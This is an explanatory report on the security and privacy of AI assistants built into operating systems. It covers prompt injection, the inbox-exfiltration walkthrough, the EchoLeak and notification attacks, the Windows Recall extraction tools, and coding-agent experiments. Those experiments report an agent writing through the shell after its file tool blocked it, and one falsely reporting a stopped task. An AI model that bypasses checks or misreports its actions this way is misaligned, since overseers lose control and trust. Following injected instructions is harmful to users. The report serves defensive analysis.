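# Building language models into operating systems: security and privacy choices made early or added later

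## What changes when a language model is built into the operating system

An operating system, such as Windows, macOS, Android or iOS, is the software that manages a computer's hardware and controls which programs may use its memory, files, camera and network. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict how a text will continue. It can answer questions, summarise documents and write commands for other software. Since 2024, Microsoft, Apple, Google and ByteDance have been building language models into operating systems. Depending on the product, these models can read the screen, search the user's files and mail, or operate apps.

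An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools or operating apps in a loop. It is deeply integrated when it is part of the operating system, or when it has access to the screen, files, apps or input that an ordinary app could not get. This access changes what the operating system has to defend. Older protections keep programs apart and keep strangers out of the user's account. But an assistant with the user's own permissions also reads emails, web pages and notifications, which strangers can write, and this text can change what the assistant does next.

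Some manufacturers dealt with security and privacy before release, and others after customers were relying on the product. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) express the usual view of this timing: "Integrity isn't a feature you add; it's an architecture you choose." Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about later repair in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They tested four open-source agents and concluded that well-understood techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, although some agent functions remain insecure by design.

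### How an operating system protects its users

When a person logs in to an account, programs in that session can open the account's files. Each running program is a process with its own region of memory, which the processor stops other processes from reading. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at the processor's most privileged level, called ring 0. Ordinary programs run at a lower level and have to go through the kernel to open a file, make a network connection or start a new process.

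Phones add a sandbox around each app, with private storage and a separate permission for each shared resource, such as contacts or the microphone. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), this works because an app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance, the user can see them, and an analyst can compare them with the code. The scheme is based on least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Desktop systems have followed this rule less closely. A traditional desktop program can open any file its user can, whether or not it needs to. Engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that a program has only because of whose account it runs in.

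A reference monitor is a check that every access must pass, that the programs it checks cannot alter, and that is small enough to verify. James Anderson set out these criteria in 1972. The trusted computing base is broader and includes every component that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold, including the hardware, the kernel and the monitor itself. Engineers try to keep it small because each addition is another component that can fail.

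None of these mechanisms checks what the user intends. The operating system treats a click in an unlocked session as the user's wish, and when a program asks for a file, the system checks the account's rights but not the reason for the request. This worked for decades because plain text could not act by itself. To misuse an account, an attacker had to run code in it or persuade the user to do the damage.

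### Three degrees of integration

A chat app is the shallowest way to add a language model to an operating system. It runs in a sandbox like any other app, receives what the user types or pastes, and returns text. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) compares the risks of a simple chat app with those of an agent that has tools. In the chat app, a manipulated prompt might make the model break its rules or leak what it has stored about the user. If the model can call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Microsoft was then adding to Windows 11, the prompt could lead to full remote code execution, which the company ranks as the most severe kind of attack.

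A function-calling assistant uses actions that apps have declared in advance, such as creating a calendar entry or sending a message. It picks the action and fills in the date, the recipient or the text. If the call passes through the operating system, the system can detect that a message is about to go to a particular address, and can block it or prompt the user for approval.

A screen agent needs no declarations, so it can work in apps whose developers never planned for it. It receives screenshots, or the descriptions of buttons and text that apps supply for screen readers, and injects taps and keystrokes. The drawback is that the operating system registers only a tap at some position, and the same tap can open a photo or confirm a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues consider rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes brittle. They point to ceLLMate, a design for browser agents that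 checks the web requests the clicks produce, because a request shows what the action is.

Everything visible on the screen also becomes input to the model. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and Derqui (2026) planted adversarial text where two phone-agent frameworks would read it through Android's accessibility data. The attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time against MobileRun running Gemma4:31B and 15.0% of the time against Mobile-Use running Qwen3.6:35B. Both the framework and the model differed, so either could explain why Mobile-Use was more resistant.

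The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 reports the results of one test by type of agent work. The security firm Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts, and their chance of success was 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The coding figure is the least comparable because safety filters passed roughly half of those runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of the runs with graphical interfaces or tools. Differences between the test scenarios may also explain part of the gap, but the results are consistent with the argument that graphical interfaces are harder to defend.

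### Instructions and data in one stream

The software around a language model assembles the model's input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the sequence starts with the maker's standing instructions, stored memory, tool descriptions and the user's request. Whenever the model calls a tool, the software adds the result to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. If the result is an email, its sender has written part of the model's input. All four agents in the study mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way.

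The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022 for attacks in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the user asked the model to read. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably rank instructions by source. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model into breaking its maker's rules, and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

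Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command separately from the data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model can't make this separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Raghavan and Schneier add that attackers can imitate the usual substitutes. They can write the same delimiters that developers use to mark off data, or claim a high rank for their own instructions if the model has been trained to rank them.

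Stripping every instruction out of incoming content would not work either, because users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. Likewise, an agent can learn to use a tool only if the tool's documentation changes its behaviour. The researchers distinguish helpful text from an attack by who supplied it and how far it shifts the task.

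An assistant built into the operating system can become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) traces the idea to 1988, when Norm Hardy described a compiler with permission to write in a system directory. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that directory named it as the destination for some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills. Similarly, an email sender who can't open the recipient's documents could trick an assistant that can. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) calls this effect implicit privilege escalation.

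A confused deputy of the kind Hardy described can be repaired, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage instead. For example, he favours reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could.

If the model itself decides which instructions to obey, it is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the traditional parts of that base behave predictably, whereas a model that correctly denies access 99% of the time still has failures that attackers can search for.

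Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Eleven had carried over intact and 65 were missing, and most of the missing ones were protections. In experiments, an agent could use its command shell to make a file write that its file tool had refused, so the check failed Anderson's requirement that it be impossible to bypass. The researchers attribute the gaps to agent developers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating-system designers assumed a running program might be hostile. Coding agents run on top of an operating system, so the counts do not apply directly to assistants inside Windows or Android.

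### An inbox summary, step by step

Suppose an assistant can read files and send messages, and a user asks it to summarize their inbox. One of the emails contains instructions to find a private document and send it to an outside address. Anthropic uses nearly the same example to explain the risk that an assistant may follow such instructions.

1. The email arrives. The mail filter looks for spam, dangerous attachments and suspicious links. This message consists of ordinary prose, and anybody may write to an email address, so it passes.
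2. The user unlocks the device and makes the request. The login check works, since the request is genuine. Everything the assistant does afterwards in the session now counts as the user's doing.
3. The assistant opens the inbox. It has permission to read mail and needs it for the task. That permission controls access to the messages and has no bearing on what their contents may cause.
4. The software places the email beside the user's request in the model's input. Process isolation still keeps other programs out of this memory, but both texts are already inside it, in one token sequence with no boundary between them.
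5. The model follows the planted text and calls the file search. The file system finds that the account owns the document and opens it. This is ambient authority at work. Summarising mail requires no access to documents, so least privilege would have ended the attack here.
6. The assistant sends the document. A firewall sees an approved messaging app contacting its usual server, and the log shows the user as sender. The user receives a good summary of the remaining mail.

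The harm in this sequence comes from combining two actions the user allows, reading a file and sending a message, so no single permission fails. *AgenticOS* (2026) lists such capability-composition attacks as a separate threat. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls the last step, in which the agent's message goes out as the owner's, an owner-equivalent action. A confirmation dialog could still interrupt the sequence if it shows the real recipient and attachment and the user reads them.

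Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a case of this weakness in a production system, the EchoLeak attack that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A single email contained hidden instructions, and Copilot followed them when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. The data leaked through an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything and saw no sign of the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known use.

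### How the odds accumulate

Models ignore many injected instructions, and the sequence above breaks off whenever the model does so at step 5. An attacker can try again, however. Let each hostile item succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One item fails with probability 1-p, and all n items fail with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1-(1-p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1-0.99^100, or about 63%.

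Attacks on the best models now succeed in less than 1% of attempts. In the Gray Swan test, they succeeded in five of 7,124 runs (0.07%) against Claude Fable 5.1, including the 23% of runs in which an older model answered in its place. At that rate, the formula gives a 0.7% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 1.0% in fifteen, matching Anthropic's reported figures. An attacker would need almost a thousand items for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Among other developers' models, the strongest had a 9.2% attack success rate after fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Under the independence assumption, that range implies roughly 2% to 5% per attempt. Gray Swan had selected attacks that worked across many models, so ordinary hostile mail would succeed less often.

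Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. A single attempt against a system that operated a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the formula, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86% of the time, but the measured rate was 78.6% within two hundred attempts, and 57.1% with safeguards on. Some scenarios probably resisted repeated attempts, while others failed quickly. Correlation can also help the attacker, because if an email sent to a million people whose phones run the same model works on one of them, it may well work on most.

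How far better training can reduce p is disputed. The Decoder reported in 2026 that no attack on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 test scenarios, and compared this with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Such results depend on the attacks tested. The same article reported a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

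### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent can be used to steal data when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read a secret and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen the problem, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, while the model remained as susceptible to malicious instructions as before.

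An operating-system assistant tends to meet the three conditions because each one makes it useful. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, according to Scientific American, a presenter had the new Siri fetch a football schedule online, search old messages for a mention of coconut cookies, and prepare an invitation to a group chat. An assistant needs private data to do more than search the web, untrusted content to read mail, and an outgoing channel to answer it. Outgoing channels are also hard to count, since loading an image or offering a link can send data out.

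Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid putting the three together. On a phone or a desktop, the manufacturer has already combined them, and the user can only switch functions off. Designers have looked for ways to keep the functions while making the combination less dangerous. These include containers, which limit what the agent can reach, and information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and who may receive it.

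The trifecta covers only data theft. A model that reads untrusted content and can take actions could also follow an injected instruction to delete photographs or pay a false invoice, even if it has no access to private data.

### Attackers, entry points and harms

A threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and how. The assets here include the user's files, messages and passwords, as well as the user's authority and the original intent of a request, both of which *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists as assets. The table separates security harms, which are wrong actions, from privacy harms, which are the gathering or disclosure of personal data and can occur even when every component works as designed.

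| Attacker | Assets at risk | Entry points | Security harm | Privacy harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender of content | The assistant's authority, files, messages | Emails, web pages, shared documents, notifications | Messages, payments or deletions the user did not request | Private data goes to a stranger |
| Malicious app | Data and functions of other apps | Text on its own screen, accessibility labels, notifications | Actions that its own permissions forbid | The assistant passes on data from other apps |
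| Compromised tool | Passwords, access tokens, task data | Tool descriptions, results, updates | Malicious code runs, or false results steer the task | The tool collects whatever the assistant sends it |
| Service provider, or an intruder on its servers | Requests, screen contents, stored history | Cloud processing, logs, model updates | A changed model misbehaves on many devices at once | The provider keeps, reuses or discloses the data |
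| Thief or abuser with the device | Activity history, the assistant's memory, open accounts | An unlocked session, a known PIN | Actions in the owner's name | A quick search through months of private life |

The attacker most distinctive to agents is the sender of content. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* describes this attacker as "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning that the owner has opened the channel without trusting everyone who can write to it. Notifications are one such channel and are easily overlooked. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported on a way to take over Google's Gemini assistant on Android through notifications. A malicious app can exploit the same weakness by placing text where the assistant will read it, which lets the app reach beyond its own sandbox.

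In May 2025 Microsoft listed threats that an agentic Windows would have to address, including tool poisoning, leaked credentials, weak vetting of MCP servers and lack of containment. Threats from the service provider and from the person holding the device get less attention than compromised tools. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* excludes physical access and collusion by the model's provider. That scope is reasonable for a study of injected text but too narrow for a phone, which someone may lose or a partner may pick up.

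Privacy needs separate consideration because the usual security measures do little to protect it. To carry out tasks across apps, Siri draws on mail, photographs, messages and calendars that Apple had spent years keeping separate. According to Scientific American, encryption protects such data in storage and transit but doesn't stop an assistant from misusing the access it has. Larger requests also go to servers, where Apple promises not to retain the data. Outsiders can test part of such a promise through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what software a machine is running.

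Christodorescu and colleagues see an ongoing conflict between consent and usefulness, because wider access makes the agent better at its tasks. Asking the user to confirm each payment reduces wrong actions without changing what data the assistant collects. Processing everything on the device keeps the data from the provider, but anyone who can unlock the device can still read any history the assistant stores there.

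## Windows Recall: a screen history redesigned before release

Windows Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text, and lets the user search months of past activity by describing what they remember. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June with Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers that have a chip for running AI models. Microsoft released it to customers ten months late, in April 2025, with a different security architecture. Recall takes no actions for the user, so it isn't an agent, but it is deeply integrated because it records what other apps display.

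### The first version

Microsoft described Recall as a "completely private" photographic memory in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), and said that the PC itself encrypted, stored and analysed the screenshots. According to Directions on Microsoft (2024), a firm that analyses the company's products, Recall had received little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted the launch to be a surprise.

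The security researcher Kevin Beaumont obtained the software before Copilot+ PCs went on sale and ran it on an unsupported machine. He found that Recall wrote the text from each screenshot into an SQLite database file in the user's own folder. The text was not encrypted within the file. *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, a collection of reactions to the feature, quotes Beaumont's reply to Microsoft's assurance that a hacker could not extract the data remotely. He said he had already automated the extraction. *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (Willison, 2024) describes a test in which Beaumont ran an ordinary infostealer, malware that gathers files and passwords and sends them to a criminal. Microsoft Defender detected it, but the automatic response took more than ten minutes, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data.

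Microsoft's claim of encryption rested largely on full-drive encryption, which protects a computer stolen while it is switched off. Once the user has logged in, Windows decrypts files for any program with permission to open them. Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasn't Earned* records that Ars Technica repeated Beaumont's work on a Windows developer machine and confirmed that the data was easy to find and read. OSNews quotes Ars Technica's report that anyone who could log in to any account on the computer could read another user's history.

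File permissions were the remaining barrier. James Forshaw, a Windows security specialist, at first assumed that Microsoft had set them properly, but he withdrew that assumption on 5 June in an update to *Working your way Around an ACL* (2024). Windows opened the files only to a process whose access token, the record of its identity and rights, marked it as part of Recall. But even without administrator rights, an ordinary program could borrow that token from AIXHost.exe, a Recall process running under the same account. It could also rewrite the permissions, because the user owned the files. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, released a tool called TotalRecall that could pull everything from the main database, according to Rigby's *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall AI*.

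Beaumont quoted a warning in Microsoft's FAQ that Recall "will not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers." In further posts, Beaumont showed a search that brought up a WhatsApp chat, and reported that excluding a website from Recall worked in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Chrome. Recall also recorded private windows in Firefox and Tor Browser, though not copy-protected video. The Verge noted that users had to opt out of this recording. Only weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told employees to put security ahead of new features.

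The threedots.ovh blog post *Recall* (2024) acknowledges that malware on a Windows PC could already read browser histories and documents, but concludes that Recall gave an intruder more. Browser caches expire and miss many pages, while Recall collected everything predictably in one searchable place and could keep a copy of something the user had since deleted.

### Postponement and redesign

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to encrypt the search index, and to require Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, it withdrew the general preview and said that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing program would get Recall first. Microsoft published the full design on 27 September in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Insiders received Recall that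 November, according to a timeline by the blogger Vivian Voss. The general rollout began in April 2025, still labeled a preview, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that the European Economic Area would not get it until later in the year.

| | First version, May 2024 | Redesign, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | On, with an opt-out | Off until the user turns it on |
| Encryption | Mainly that of the whole drive; programs could read the text after login | Recall encrypts every snapshot and the search index separately |
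| Keys | No effective separate key protecting the text database | A security chip protects the keys, which work only inside the enclave and belong to one user's Windows Hello identity |
| Sign-in | The ordinary Windows login | A Windows Hello check to open the timeline, search or change settings, with a time limit |
| Processing | Ordinary processes on the PC | An isolated enclave on the PC |
| Sensitive content | No filter for passwords or account numbers | A filter, on by default, for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers |
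| Removal | Users could switch off snapshots and delete them | Users can also remove the whole feature from Windows |

Microsoft says the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such details, which is a weaker promise than keeping them out. The filter uses the same software libraries as Purview, Microsoft's product for finding confidential data in businesses. Recall also stores its security settings in the enclave and returns them to safe defaults if it detects tampering. This time Microsoft's attack team spent months reviewing the design and running penetration tests, and an outside security firm did a separate review.

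### How the enclave works

The kernel can normally read all of a computer's memory, so malware that takes over the kernel can too. Virtualization-based security (VBS) adds a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the kernel and divides the memory. The enclave runs in a part that Microsoft calls Virtual Trust Level 1, and the hypervisor keeps ordinary Windows, including its kernel, out of it. Malvica and Van Bockhaven write in *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part I)* that only code running within an enclave can access the data there.

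The encryption keys depend on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores a record of how the PC started. If the PC did not boot securely, it cannot obtain the keys. When the user opens Recall, Windows Hello checks that they are present and authorises the enclave to work. The enclave decrypts the relevant data, runs the search, and releases the results to a background program called the Snapshot Service. Windows runs this service as a protected process, as it does antivirus software, which restricts other programs' access to its memory. The user interface then draws the timeline on the screen. It runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft classes it as untrusted.

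This defeats the attacks of 2024. A thief with the drive, another user of the PC, or an infostealer that copies the database gets only encrypted data. Even an administrator, or malware in the kernel, cannot read the enclave's memory directly. This protection depends on the hypervisor and the enclave's own code, so both are part of the trusted computing base. Outflank's *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part II)* describes how an enclave may leak or overwrite its own protected memory if it does not check the memory addresses that outside programs pass to it.

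An enclave offers much less protection against somebody who can pass the sign-in. Microsoft requires a face or fingerprint to set up Recall but accepts a PIN afterwards, in case a sensor breaks. A partner who knows the PIN may therefore be able to open the timeline. The enclave also cannot protect data after releasing it, which it must do for the user to see anything. Microsoft therefore makes authorisation expire after a time, which restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's sign-in, according to the September 2024 document. It also limits the number and rate of requests to slow down malicious programs.

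### Taking the data after sign-in

Early reviews agreed that the released version was safer but did not settle whether anyone should use it. Ars Technica, in a passage that OSNews reproduced in 2025, called it much better than the version that had caused the controversy, but found that it still required more trust than Microsoft had earned. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's security office was harsher, strongly urging administrators on 14 April 2025 to disable Recall.

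Hagenah then tested the point at which data leaves the enclave. His tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, runs as an ordinary program in the user's account. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that it inserts a code library into AIXHost.exe, the process whose token Forshaw was able to borrow in 2024. After the user signs in with Windows Hello, the inserted code calls Recall's legitimate interfaces and collects the decrypted content. The tool needs no administrator rights and does not break the encryption or the enclave.

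So once the user has signed in, the tool can take more than what the user looks at. It can obtain earlier records as well as new ones, and can continue after the user closes Recall, according to the Ars Technica report summarised in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. It can also delete the entire database without a Windows Hello check. Beaumont independently confirmed the extraction, as daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* notes.

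Hagenah sent Microsoft his source code on 6 March 2026. On 3 April the company closed the case, finding that the tool operated within Recall's documented design. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, said the access was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls" and did not bypass a security boundary, according to PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. Weston pointed to the time limit and the protection against repeated requests. Particle.news' *New Tool Claims to Pull Windows Recall Data as Microsoft Defends Protections* reports that Hagenah says he can get around the time limits.

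The two sides largely agree on what the tool does but disagree about what Microsoft had promised. Windows has traditionally let programs in the same account reach each other's data, so Weston is right that the tool crosses no formal boundary. (Microsoft later introduced separate accounts for agents.) But a customer who read in 2024 that Recall restricts malware that takes advantage of a user's sign-in could reasonably have expected it to withstand this attack. If Hagenah is right about the time limits, that restriction is weak.

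The redesign still made theft harder. In 2024 malware only had to copy one file. Now it has to stay on the PC undetected until the user opens Recall, which some users will seldom do, but it can then get the same long history. PC Gamer suggests that a complete fix would mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. A partial fix may be easier, because Microsoft already runs the Snapshot Service as a protected process and could try to give the display process similar protection. Malware could then still capture whatever appeared on the screen, but would have more difficulty requesting the rest of the history.

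### Microsoft's case for local processing and choice

Microsoft argues that people forget where they saw things, and that Recall can find a web page or a presentation when a browser history or file search fails. Recall processes the snapshots on the PC, does not send them to Microsoft or other companies, and does not use them to train the AI on Copilot+ PCs. Users can pause recording, exclude apps and websites, choose how long Recall keeps its records, and delete any of them. An employer's IT department can stop staff from saving snapshots but cannot turn saving on for them.

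Recall processes snapshots locally, so Microsoft has no central store of them to lose, and Recall needs no counterpart to Private Cloud Compute, the attested servers Apple uses for larger Siri requests. Researchers, however, have mostly been concerned with attackers on the PC itself. The second version offers a more meaningful choice because it no longer records the screen if the user ignores the setup question, though only the PC's user makes that choice.

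### People and apps that never chose it

A screenshot often contains other people's information. Someone who sends a private message, shares a document or joins a video call has no say in whether the other person's PC keeps a picture of it. A message that its sender later deletes could survive in a snapshot. Snapshots on employees' PCs can also contain customers' information. Threedots.ovh points out that businesses often have to delete records after a set time, and that customers in many countries have the right to correct errors in them. Both are harder to do when copies are spread across many PCs.

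App developers had little control either. Before the planned launch in 2024, an app could use a Windows interface to delete an activity from the record, but Microsoft had not published how this fitted Recall's security model. Websites could not mark a page as too sensitive to keep. Before Recall, developers could assume that Windows recorded the screen only when a user took a screenshot or started a recording.

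In May 2025, the messaging service Signal introduced a workaround that stops Recall from capturing its window in Windows 11 by default, as Joshua Lund (2025) explains in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. Signal sets the copy-protection flag that film and television services can use to make a window appear blank in screenshots. The flag blocks every other screenshot too, and may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight. Users who need these tools can turn the protection off after a warning. Each user's setting covers only their own computer, so a correspondent who turns the protection off may let Recall store both sides of a conversation.

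Lund complains that Microsoft left Signal no other option, although Recall already excludes the private windows of supported browsers. He argues that private messages deserve at least the same care. He worries more about AI agents with broad permissions, which could "break the blood-brain barrier between applications and operating systems." Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but the app has to decrypt a message to display it. An operating system that reads the display gets the text without breaking the encryption, so Signal can no longer promise who or what will see it. Lund wants system makers to let developers refuse such access, and says Signal would otherwise have to stop supporting those platforms.

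This demand has two problems. The first is that an app has always had to trust the operating system beneath it. Windows could technically read Signal's window long before Recall, but Recall made it routine to read the window and keep the result. The second is that a developer's refusal can overrule the PC's owner, who may have good reasons to want a screen reader or an assistant to work in every app. Threedots.ovh proposes letting websites mark sensitive content and letting users override the mark. This seems a better compromise than the copy-protection flag, which treats Recall and a magnifier the same way. When an assistant also operates apps, refusals affect competition too, as when Chinese apps blocked the assistant on the Doubao phone.

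### What the redesign could not reach

Microsoft could replace Recall's defaults, storage and keys within months because hardly anyone was using it. No customers had histories to convert, and few programs relied on the old database. The company also had most of the parts. Copilot+ PCs already came with the security chip, secure startup and Windows Hello hardware that the new design required, and Windows had used similar isolation to protect passwords. The main drawbacks were the delay and the damage to Microsoft's reputation. In September 2026, Windows Central wrote that the launch had tarnished the Copilot+ PC brand and that Microsoft and PC makers were quietly abandoning it (Slashdot, *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?*, 2026).

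The redesign kept the central record of content from all apps, since that record is the product. It also kept the Windows rule that programs in the same account can interfere with each other. Changing that rule would be a true retrofit, because decades of desktop software depend on it. Moving the record into an enclave made it harder to steal, but did not reduce what a thief could learn from it or how many of other people's messages it contained.

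Microsoft appears to have doubts about the product too. Windows Central's *You won* reported in January 2026 that, according to people familiar with the company's plans, Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea further. In April, according to GeekWire, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it. FinanzNachrichten's *Windows 11*, a brief report from November 2026, says Microsoft apparently plans a wider rollout after some changes.

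Meanwhile, Microsoft has been testing an app called Context Vault, codenamed Project Pantheon. Unlike Recall, it stores only the pages, files, screenshots and recordings that a user decides to save (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). Users have to get it from the Microsoft Store, whereas Recall comes with Windows, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*. Microsoft has not said that it will release the app or replace Recall with it.

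Context Vault would collect far less data about people who never agreed to its collection, but the test version lacks some of Recall's other protections. It can use AI models in the cloud, and it includes an MCP server through which outside tools such as Claude and Cursor could read the saved material. If one of those tools also reads web pages and can send data out, it meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Huculak reports that Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public release.

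## Agents on the Windows desktop: from the user's full authority to containers

The redesign of Recall kept the Windows rule that programs in the same account can reach each other's data. This rule matters more when one of the programs is an agent. A coding agent or personal assistant installed on a PC usually runs in the user's account, with ambient authority over their files and logged-in services.

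Between October 2025 and November 2026, Microsoft built an alternative to running agents with the user's full authority, in which agents get their own accounts or run in containers. Containment means running an agent or its code inside a boundary that limits what it can reach and is enforced from outside. Many agents were already popular when the containers arrived, so much of the protection depends on whether their developers adopt them.

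### OpenClaw and the coding agents

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs continuously on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps, and works with files, shell commands, email, calendars and online accounts. By May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share software, making it the sixth most-starred project there.

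OpenClaw can also extend itself by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions for some kind of task and may include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. OpenClaw itself had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities by April, five of them critical.

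Phone-style permissions fit skills badly because they depend on an app doing a fixed set of things. A skill only describes how to reach a goal. The model chooses the actions at run time, and they can vary with the task and with what else the model has read.

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI work from the command line, where they edit a developer's files, run commands and start helper agents. By default, Codex CLI uses a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces, while Claude Code asks for approval. Developers who find these restrictions slow can choose a bypass mode that runs commands with their full authority.

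### Missing protections inside coding agents

Li and colleagues took their list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks rather than from research on agents, so that it would include protections that agent developers had never considered. They searched product documentation, source code and published research for a counterpart to each. Besides the 11 that had carried over and the 65 that were missing, they found 26 in a weakened form and 14 that behave differently from the originals. A weakened protection relies on the model following an instruction, or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. They consider weakened protections the most dangerous result because the system looks protected.

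They based 84 of the verdicts on their own analysis of how the products work. They tested another 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, starting each run in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls. This showed whether the software would block an action regardless of what the model decided. Other runs used a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with five runs for each combination. The researchers checked the results by inspecting the files and processes in the container instead of relying on what the agent reported. Sixteen of the 25 results matched the earlier analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to weakened.

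Each tool had its own access checks, so a write that the file tool blocked could still go through the command shell. Gemini CLI's model used the shell to write outside the project folder in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Two of the agents had the same gap in network access, because their web-fetching tool checked addresses and their shell did not.

The researchers also forged an entry in a saved session, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. In all 45 runs, a helper agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process was still running.

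Models sometimes compensated for a missing check. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the agent preserved someone else's simultaneous edit to a file, although most of the tools for writing files would have overwritten it. This behaviour is useful, but an attacker who can influence the model may be able to change it.

The experiments covered three products and one model, and did not test the interactive interface that most developers use. Five successes in five runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. Even so, the researchers calculate that if their untested verdicts were wrong as often as the tested ones, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would be missing.

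The study supports containers because a sandbox around the whole agent can meet all three of Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, while rules written in the prompt meet none. But a sandbox doesn't protect saved sessions, memory or messages from helpers inside the agent, and the agent still can't undo a task that fails halfway.

### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues treat the language model like an operating system user who might fall for any trick, so the software around the model has to enforce the rules, as a kernel does. They chose the most popular project on GitHub from each of four groups. OpenClaw represented general assistants. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many of its tools in sandboxes, and Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code. Nvidia's NemoClaw puts an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, because adding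 security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone.

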